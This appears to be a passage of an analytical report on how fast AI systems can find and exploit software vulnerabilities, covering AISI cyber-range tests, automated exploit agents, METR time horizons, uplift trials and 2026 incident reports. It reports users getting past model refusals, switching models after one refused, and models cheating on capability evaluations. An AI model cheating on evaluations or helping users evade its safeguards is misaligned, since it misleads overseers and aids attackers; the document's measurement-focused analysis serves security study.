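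Two weeks later, AISI tested GPT-5.5. Resilient Cyber reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert tasks, while Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. The 2.8-point gap between the top two models means little, because Mythos Preview's score changed by more than four points between the two reports.

The first version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, in three of ten attempts, and a newer version completed it in six of ten (Shah, May 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). AISI's first report on GPT-5.5 gives one completion, while Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives three. With only ten attempts, chance could easily explain differences of this size. Three successes in ten is compatible with a true success rate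 anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The average number of steps gives a steadier comparison. It rose from 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview in April to 28.5 for the most capable US models by July. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the attack once in ten attempts.

Kimi K3 matters because Moonshot AI planned to release it as an open-weight model, which people could run without the company's supervision. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February. That suggests a lag of about four months. But GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps on The Last Ones, five fewer than Opus 4.6, so the lag may be longer for complete attacks. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to ten months, though AISI found that the gap later narrowed.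 Capability tests on closed models may therefore give some months' warning before attackers can run similarly capable models themselves.

The older tests were becoming too easy to measure further progress. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of AISI's short tasks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for assessing the most capable models.

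AISI responded with harder networks. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The successful models did their own security research and built their own tools, something AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

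Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the time and cost:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The success rate distinguishes GPT-5.6 Sol from the two newer models, but it shows no progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. However, GPT-6.2 Astra finished in a little over a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed, at about 40% of the cost.

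### Exploits for a few dollars

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-Genie, a group of AI agents built to reproduce large numbers of published vulnerabilities cheaply. The agents read a CVE record, rebuild the vulnerable program, write an exploit and check that it works. They used OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which are now outdated.

CVE-Genie reproduced 428 (51%) of 841 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and May 2025, all in software with public source code, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. For 231 of the 428, the public advisory contained no example exploit. In the runs used to set CVE-Genie's limits, successes averaged about $2 and 18 minutes, while failures averaged up to $4 and 35 minutes.

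CVE-Genie ran with limits of $5 and 45 minutes. *FORGE* (2026), a later paper on a similar system, attributes 198 of CVE-Genie's 413 failures to exceeding these limits, 110 to problems setting up the program and 52 to other errors. With higher limits, CVE-Genie would probably have reproduced more than 51% of the vulnerabilities.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Ullah and colleagues chose 15 vulnerabilities that CVE-Genie, which divides the work among specialised agents, could reproduce consistently. A single agent with the same tools reproduced none of them. A test of one simple agent can therefore badly underestimate what the same model would do in a better system.

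How quickly AI can exploit a new vulnerability also depends partly on how much the vendor has published. CVE-Genie reproduced only ten of the same 15 vulnerabilities without the patch, and nine with only the short CVE description. For one vulnerability, it took nine minutes and cost $0.67 with the patch but no advisory, compared with 20 minutes and $4.50 over two runs with only the description.

Ullah and colleagues cite a project in which people spent more than 3,600 hours trying to reproduce 368 memory flaws, or nearly ten hours each. Dividing ten hours by 18 minutes would not give a meaningful estimate of how much faster AI is, because only about 3% of CVE-Genie's vulnerabilities were memory flaws, and it did poorly on some kinds of them.

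Three studies from 2026 report costs for related tasks, and two of them also report times. *NICE* (Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on rebuilding vulnerable systems and running exploits that were already public. *PoCEvolve* (2026) tested several versions of a system that writes exploits from patches, with different models. *V2E* (Zhang et al., 2026) tested flaws in smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money.

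| Study | Success rate | Average time per vulnerability | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 54.5% of 110 | – | $0.73 |
| *PoCEvolve*, simpler version with GPT-4o-mini | 28.4% | 6 minutes | $0.03 |
| *PoCEvolve*, simpler version with Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.3% | 45 minutes | $0.12 |
| Zhang et al. | – | 17.5 minutes | $0.71 |

The tasks are too different for the figures to be read as a ranking. The agents tested by Nguyen and colleagues did not have to invent the exploit, but they had to recreate old software, which an attacker with a live target would not need to do.

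Part of the time measured in such tests doesn't depend on the model's speed. In Zhang et al.'s system, compiling and running the exploits took about eight of the 17.5 minutes. A model that wrote each draft instantly would still take about eight minutes, unless it needed fewer drafts.

Researchers also start and stop timing at different points. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for mobile software, agents had two hours to work, but some recorded times reached almost two and a quarter hours because they included setting up and shutting down the test environment.

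Even when models attempt identical tasks, elapsed time depends partly on the company hosting the model. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview took an average of 63 turns and 21 minutes to reach the faulty code. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took 144 turns and nearly four hours, which is about twice as many turns but 11 times as long. Lee and Brumley set their budget in turns because some providers limit how quickly customers can use a model. The delay would also slow an attacker, so a good test should report both turns and elapsed time.

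### Missing failures

The average time for successful runs can make a weak model look fast because it excludes failed runs. The last two columns of the next table therefore show the total time and cost of all 898 ExploitGym runs divided by the number of successes.

| Model | Successes | Average time, successes only | Average time, all runs | Total running time per success | Total cost per success |
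|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 55 minutes | 102 minutes | 9.7 hours | Not published |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 50 minutes | 70 minutes | 8.7 hours | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 51 minutes | 104 minutes | 29 hours | $423 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 18 minutes | 67 minutes | 67 hours | $1,303 |

Counting failed attempts, Opus 4.6 needed almost seven times as much running time per success as Mythos Preview. Its successful attempts were three times as fast on average, but it succeeded only on the 15 vulnerabilities that were easiest for it, while Mythos Preview's average includes many harder ones.

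The totals probably overstate what an exploit would cost an experienced attacker, because some of the 898 vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit and such an attacker would skip many of those. However, every model was tested on the same list.

Counting the time spent on failed attempts also doesn't fully correct for difficulty. In the *PoCEvolve* tests, GPT-4o-mini needed about 21 minutes of running time per success and Qwen3.7-Plus about 52. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, still looks faster, but it exploited only a third as many vulnerabilities. A fairer comparison would use only the vulnerabilities that both models exploited, or compare the time each model needed to reach the same success rate.

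Costs can mislead in the same way. Mythos Preview succeeded in all three runs on one ExploitBench vulnerability, at a median cost of $43. But its 123 runs across the experiment averaged about $204 each, for a total of about $25,000. They produced 18 complete exploits, at roughly $1,400 each. Someone could truthfully quote either $43 or $1,400 as the cost of a browser exploit by the same model in the same experiment.

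CVE-Genie's $2.77 may also understate the cost of each success. The costs of successes and failures suggest that it is the average for all 841 vulnerabilities, in which case each success cost about $5.44. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers allowed up to three tries on vulnerabilities where CVE-Genie failed.

### Retries and parallel runs

Extra attempts raise the success rate without any change in the model. In AISI's expert exercises, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of individual attempts but solved 90.5% of the exercises at least once in five attempts. ExploitBench's headline results count the best of three runs. For the 18 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview fully exploited, the median was two successful runs out of three.

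If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 71.4% and n at five, the formula gives 99.8%, well above the 90.5% that GPT-5.5 achieved. It is too optimistic because the exercises are not equally hard. The model solved some almost every time and others never, and retrying doesn't help with exercises it can't solve. Retries helped CVE-Genie because it often failed through a mistake in setting up the program, which a fresh start fixed.

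Running attempts in parallel saves time but not money. Suppose each attempt on a vulnerability lasts two hours and has an independent 20% chance of success. One machine needs five attempts on average, which take ten hours. Ten machines working at once have an 89% chance of at least one success within two hours, but they use up to 20 hours of machine time in total. If a researcher reports only "two hours", a reader can't tell whether the model became more capable or someone rented more machines.

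The two hours may matter more to a defender, who needs to know how soon an attack could begin. The defender can use the 20 hours and their cost to estimate how many attackers could afford it. A useful report would give both times, along with the cost, the number of attempts and how many failed.

Resilient Cyber describes the fastest single case, in which a system called MOAK exploited one vulnerability in 21 minutes. This is the least informative figure because it doesn't show how long exploits typically take. MOAK also exploited 174 of 178 vulnerabilities, a far higher rate than any model achieved on ExploitGym. However, all 178 came from lists of vulnerabilities that attackers had already exploited, so they were known to be exploitable. ExploitGym includes many flaws for which no one has ever written an exploit.

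### What the tests leave out

Even the hardest tests have no people defending the network. In The Last Ones, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. This could matter a great deal in a 15-hour attack, which defenders might notice and stop.

Zorz lists further limits that AISI acknowledged. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended.

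The tests also leave out the choice of target. Researchers give the model a vulnerable program, often with its source code and the exact version. A criminal group has to find out which organisations run that program, which of them have not installed the patch, and whether attacking them would be profitable. The time to exploit in the field includes this work and any delay before the group notices the disclosure, so an 18-minute exploit in the laboratory does not imply an attack 18 minutes after disclosure.

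An exploit that works in a test may also be unreliable elsewhere. ExploitBench requires each exploit to work in three rounds with a different memory layout, a stricter standard than a single success. But it always uses the same version of the program, and a real attacker may not know which version the victim has. Lee and Brumley warn against reading their scores as the rate at which real attacks would succeed.

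Other omissions may cause the tests to understate what attackers could do with the models. ExploitGym allowed one attempt per vulnerability and provided no specialised hacking tools. AISI expects that the models would do better on Zero Energy with a larger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Most of these tests also switch off the safeguards that ordinary users face. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on and used their normal instructions, the filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts to write an exploit. A criminal with an ordinary account would have got much less from GPT-5.5 than its 120 successes suggest, unless they found a way around the filters. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the UK AISI and CAISI evaluation, so its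 scores are a better guide to what an attacker could get from it.

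## Measuring AI in human hours: time horizons and uplift trials

CVE-Genie's 18-minute exploits had no matching human times. Two kinds of study do include human working time. Time-horizon studies measure a task's length by how long it takes a person, then estimate the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate. Uplift trials compare what people achieve with and without AI.

Either result is easy to confuse with the model's own speed. Suppose a security expert needs four hours to break into a practice server. An old model and a new one each work for 20 minutes per attempt, but the old one succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 50%. An expert who starts with a model spends another ten minutes setting it up and checking the result, and does the whole job by hand if the model fails.

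| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's time without AI | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Model's running time per attempt | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Model's success rate on this task | 30% | 50% |
| Model's time horizon at 50% success | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Expert's average time with the model | 3.3 hours | 2.5 hours |

The time horizon doubled because the new model fails less often on long tasks, not because it works faster. If the company hosting the model then made it run twice as fast, each attempt would take ten minutes, but the time horizon would still be four hours.

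A time horizon is therefore a capability score expressed in hours. METR, the research non-profit that developed the measure, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a time horizon describes a task's difficulty, not how long an AI spends on it. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but it doesn't publish exact running times because they vary greatly with the hosting company and the software around the model. So a longer time horizon isn't direct evidence of time compression.

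### How researchers estimate a time horizon

METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR first pays skilled professionals, called baseliners, to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR then takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. For times of two and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five.

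The model then attempts each task six times within limits on time and tokens. An automatic scorer records each attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.

The next step is to fit a curve that relates the success rate to the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's standard equation as

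log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

where p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people time t. A more capable model has a larger α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). The new model in the example would have an α of 1.7 and a β of 0.85, with t in hours, which gives 2², or four hours. At 80% success the left side is about 1.39, and the time horizon is only about 77 minutes. Anyone who quotes a time horizon needs to give the success rate as well.

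A model succeeds about half the time, on average, on tasks as long as its 50% time horizon, but its success rate can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Doubling the human time also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using a curve that let each doubling add a different amount. They found that tasks that take humans 2–30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't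 dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

### How quickly cyber time horizons have grown

AISI applies the same idea to tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, and usually reports the time horizon at 80% success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Over a year, time horizons would grow 2.8 times at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

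The February estimate depends on only a few models. Leaving out any one of them still gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but this range reflects only the choice of models, not errors in the human times. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others.

The longest tasks matter most for the newest models, and AISI has only six that take people eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. The longest task takes people 12 hours, so the tests can't show at what length these models start to fail. That makes the upper ends of their time horizons very uncertain.

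AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a time horizon. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated network attacks, and thinks models would do even better with more. The published time horizons therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could do with the same models.

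The limit can also affect the trend, because recent models make better use of a large budget than older ones did. In a summary of later work, AISI reported that raising the limits changes how fast the most capable models appear to improve. The 4.7-month doubling time therefore applies to models on a small budget, and it might be different for an attacker with more money.

A separate study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research suggests that the token budget can have a large effect on measured time horizons. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus tested ten security professionals and found that these capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With a budget of two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had time horizons of about three hours at 50% success.

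Lyptus then gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens on the tasks it had failed. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress, though the model did not change. Some of the increase may come from the second attempt itself, since Lyptus did not also rerun the tasks the model had passed to see whether it would fail any.

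### METR's general estimates

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering and machine learning, with some in cybersecurity. In its first paper, the best models had a time horizon of around 50 minutes at 50% success, and the doubling time since 2019 was about seven months. Growth has been faster since then. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's estimate of the doubling time after 2023 as 129 days as of October 2026, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

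*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the results show that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons now double around every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year.

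| Estimate | Kind of task | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026, models since late 2024 | Cyber | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| METR, October 2026, models since 2023 | Mostly software | 4.2 months |
| METR, November 2026 | Mostly software, with longer and more open-ended tasks | 3.6 months |

The similar doubling times make it unlikely that rapid growth is an accident of one set of tasks, but models may not be able to do equally long tasks in every field. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks and three on Lyptus's, both at 50% success, although the two groups also used different token budgets.

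Models do worse when a task calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Exploit development is closer to the tasks where AI does well, because a program can check whether an exploit works. It is harder to check a model's choice of a profitable victim or its decision about whether a quiet network is a trap.

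### How much the human times matter

The human times are the weakest part of the method. METR usually has about four human attempts per task, and Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of its tasks it used an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. The problem is worse for long tasks, because paying several professionals for days of work is expensive. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

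In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, equal to about 15 months of progress at METR's recent rate. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, which is one reason it needed the November update.

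Doubling times are more dependable than individual time horizons. If every human time is half what it should be, every model's time horizon is halved too, but the growth rate stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's baseliners were consistently faster or slower than typical experts.

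Leaving out failed human attempts also makes tasks look shorter than they are. If one expert finishes in four hours and another gives up after eight, METR records four hours. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the time horizons by 28–47%. The same bias made weak models look fast in the laboratory tests.

An error that affects only long tasks could change the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and progress has been faster than the chart shows.

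METR also expects a bias in the opposite direction. Its baseliners start each task without background knowledge, so it compares them to new hires or freelancers, who would take longer than someone familiar with the project. This matters for cybersecurity because many attackers specialise. A criminal who has broken into the same brand of firewall five times might need an hour for a task that takes a hired expert a day, so a model that can do this "day's work" would save the criminal only an hour.

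Cheating can also distort the results. Metavert reports METR's finding that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. AISI reported in July 2026 finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Reviewers can correct the cases they catch, but any they miss make the estimated time horizon too long.

### Randomised trials of AI in hacking

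Time horizons measure what models can do alone. The most reliable way to measure how much AI helps a person is a randomised trial, in which researchers decide by chance who gets AI. Skill and motivation should then be about the same in both groups, so any large difference in results probably comes from the AI.

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can mislead if they weren't randomly assigned. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day hacking contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did considerably better with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. The article doesn't mention random assignment, so the less skilled teams that used AI may already have been weaker than those that didn't.

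*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent randomised trial in this field, which the research organisation RAND carried out for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges that formed three complete attacks of increasing difficulty. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half could not.

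AI made little clear difference to whether people completed the attack challenges. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among people with technical skills. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI mainly helped them get started. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant.

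These results are compatible with a substantial effect because the groups were small. If each group had 40 novices, and 20% finished without AI and 38% with it, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +37 percentage points. That range includes both no effect and a near tripling of the success rate. Researchers would need about 96 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point difference.

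The speed comparison can also mislead because it includes only people who finished. Suppose ten novices can each finish in four hours without AI, and AI cuts their time to two hours. AI also allows nine weaker novices to finish, in six hours each. The average for everyone who finished with AI is 3.9 hours, so AI seems to save almost no time, even though it halved the time for ten people and let nine others finish who otherwise couldn't. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because AI changes who finishes. The trial's figure of 2.2 could therefore be too low, or too high if AI discouraged some of the slower participants from persisting.

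The models' safeguards also reduced the benefit. Half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those people needed at least three more messages to get past a refusal. An attacker using an open-weight model with weaker safeguards might lose less time to refusals.

The trial's results were out of date before RAND published them. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out a month after the trial ended. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The trial's participants, who had eight hours and chatbots from 2025, almost never solved the harder challenges.

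In the retest, the researchers operated the agent themselves and had no comparison group, so it was not another uplift trial. They gave the agent simple instructions that required no specialist knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck, so it is reasonable to infer that many novices could do the same. But the retest didn't measure how many would succeed.

It also shows why RAND would learn little from repeating the trial with current models. If everyone with AI solves every challenge, the measured uplift is the share of people who fail without it, so a much stronger model would get the same result. Sperisen and colleagues recommend harder tests with people actively defending the network.

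### When AI feels faster than it is

The best-known evidence that people misjudge AI's effect on their speed is a trial of software developers that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

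The models in that trial, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are long outdated, so we can infer little about today's tools from the slowdown. The gap between what participants believed and what the trial measured is more useful, because it shows that experienced professionals can get even the direction of the effect wrong. An attacker's claim that AI has made them twice as fast is therefore weak evidence, and so is a survey of security staff.

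METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers, and reported on it in February 2026. With AI, ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considered these estimates unreliable and thought the real speedup was probably larger.

The main reason was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for five and make no difference to the others. If the developer submits only the five that AI doesn't speed up, the trial finds no benefit, although AI would cut the total time for all ten by a quarter. METR had also lowered the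 pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long they spent on each task.

Future trials with security professionals may face the same difficulty. Evaluators could avoid it by giving every participant AI and randomly assigning an older or newer model. This would measure how much the newer model adds, which may be what evaluators most want to know before its release, but not the total effect of AI.

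METR has also tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. A transcript records what the agent did, but somebody still has to estimate how long a person would have taken to do the same work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a whole company instead of individual tasks. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main result was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but it had no similar company without AI for comparison. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how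 METR reached its estimate.

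## Case reports of fast exploitation

A case report describes one incident in detail, so it can combine facts that catalogues and laboratory tests record separately, such as the hour an attack began and the tools the attackers used. To be good evidence that AI speeds up exploitation, a case needs a measured interval, proof that the attackers used AI, and some idea of how long they would have taken without it. The best-known cases of 2026 each lack at least one of these.

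Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* reports an attack on marimo, a program for writing and running Python code. An advisory described a critical flaw in the program on 8 April 2026, and Sysdig, a security firm, saw the first attempt to exploit it 9 hours and 41 minutes later. Nobody had published exploit code, so the attacker worked from the advisory. The speed alone is weak evidence that AI was involved, because the flaw let an attacker take control without a password, through a single connection, and a skilled person could plausibly have written the exploit in an evening.

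### A rumour of a flaw

The account Schneier relayed came from Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer science professor at Cambridge who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml. In August 2026, developers shared a patch for a security flaw for discussion, which normally takes a few days. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reports that within about ten minutes Madhavapeddy's website was receiving requests that tested for a flaw. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs were watching public code.

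Madhavapeddy then tried to find the flaw with his own AI agents. Schneier quotes him as saying he succeeded "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He could have exploited the flaw well before the public patch. Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

AI's role is a guess, although the ten-minute interval was measured. A simple script can watch a public code repository, and scanners constantly send probing requests to websites. If the site normally received one request of this kind an hour, the chance of at least one arriving in any ten-minute period would be about 15%. At one a day, the chance would be below 1%. Checking the site's earlier logs could show which rate is more accurate.

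Madhavapeddy certainly used AI in his own test, but neither Willison nor Schneier says how long the agents took. Unlike most attackers, he knew the software well and knew that the flaw was real, so he could tell when the agents had found the right one. To learn how much the rumour helped, somebody would have to run the agents many times with a true hint, a false hint and no hint.

People can also discover a flaw from a public patch. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes how, in the spring, Hyunwoo Kim realised that the fixes for a Linux flaw called Copy Fail were insufficient. Kim shared a patch publicly the same day but explained its importance only to a closed list of security engineers. Somebody else noticed the patch, understood what it meant and publicised it. An expert could have done this without AI, though few have time to read every change to every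 project.

Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, as saying that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three quarters of the new reports contained something worth examining. The increase is evidence that people are finding vulnerabilities faster, but it doesn't measure how quickly attackers exploit them.

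However, the flood of reports could also distort exploit timing. Craig-Wood says that GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days but now takes three or four weeks, so he releases fixes before the numbers arrive. A late CVE record can make an ordinary attack look like a zero-day, so AI could shorten the measured time to exploit just by delaying CVE records.

### Google's discoveries in May and November

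In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. According to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*, the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google found the flaw first and worked with the vendor to fix it.

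Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which contained an invented severity score, tutorial-style explanatory notes, and very tidy formatting. These features are good evidence that a language model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that one found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google was nevertheless highly confident that AI had done both. The flaw was a logic error, which conventional scanning tools tend to miss and language models can find by reading the program's code.

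Human reviewers can find such mistakes too, and this group already had a strong record of mass exploitation. Without AI, it might have found the flaw later or not at all. The case also has no time-to-exploit value because the attack never happened, so any dataset of exploitation dates would omit one of the most serious known cases of criminals using AI.

In November, Google found a tool aimed more directly at speed, an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits from them (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). In September, Google's analysts had said only that attackers might be automating this work. The framework shows that somebody has tried to, and the laboratory results from CVE-Genie make it likely that such a tool would work at least some of the time. But we can't tell from the tool's purpose how often it succeeds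 or how soon an attack follows.

This case is easier to compare with human work than the May case. Attackers have long studied patches by hand to find the flaws the patches fix, so a tool that does this faster is a clear example of time compression. Such a tool could still let less skilled people do work they could not do before.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The most closely timed case of the year involved two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Calif, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found this way to take over machines running PHP in early August.

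Fixing the flaws took much longer than exploiting them. Willison reproduces a timeline from another security firm, Wiz, which reported the flaws to PHP's security team on 24 August. The team acknowledged the report four weeks later and released patches on 21 October. Pearlman says the fix involved about 200 files and more than 10,000 lines of new code.

News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, when their CVE numbers appeared on forums and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. Somebody may have known about the flaws before then, because Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, writes that Amazon saw exploitation attempts dating back to 17 October. The people behind those attempts may have found the flaws independently or heard about them some other way, and they may not have been criminals.

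Two other firms recorded events to the minute. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) describes requests that its customers' servers blocked, and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) covers attacks on the firm's decoys. Their records give several possible times to exploit:

| Event that stops the clock | Date and time (UTC) | Time from CVE publication |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt seen by Amazon | 17 October | About −4 days |
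| First related activity seen by GreyNoise | 21 October, 08:36 | −5 hours 12 minutes |
| First request blocked by CrowdSec | 21 October, 10:37 | −2 hours 57 minutes |
| Listing in CISA's catalogue | 26 October | 5 days |
| First success against a GreyNoise decoy | 28 October, 05:14 | 6 days 15 hours |

PHP2Shell is a zero-day if attempts count as exploitation, and an n-day if only the successful attacks on GreyNoise's decoys count. Even those successes are not strictly exploitation in the wild, because the owner of a decoy wants attackers to break in. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert whom Greig interviewed, similarly complained that in the news coverage some companies used "exploitation" to mean targeted attacks by skilled groups, while others counted mass attempts with code that didn't work.

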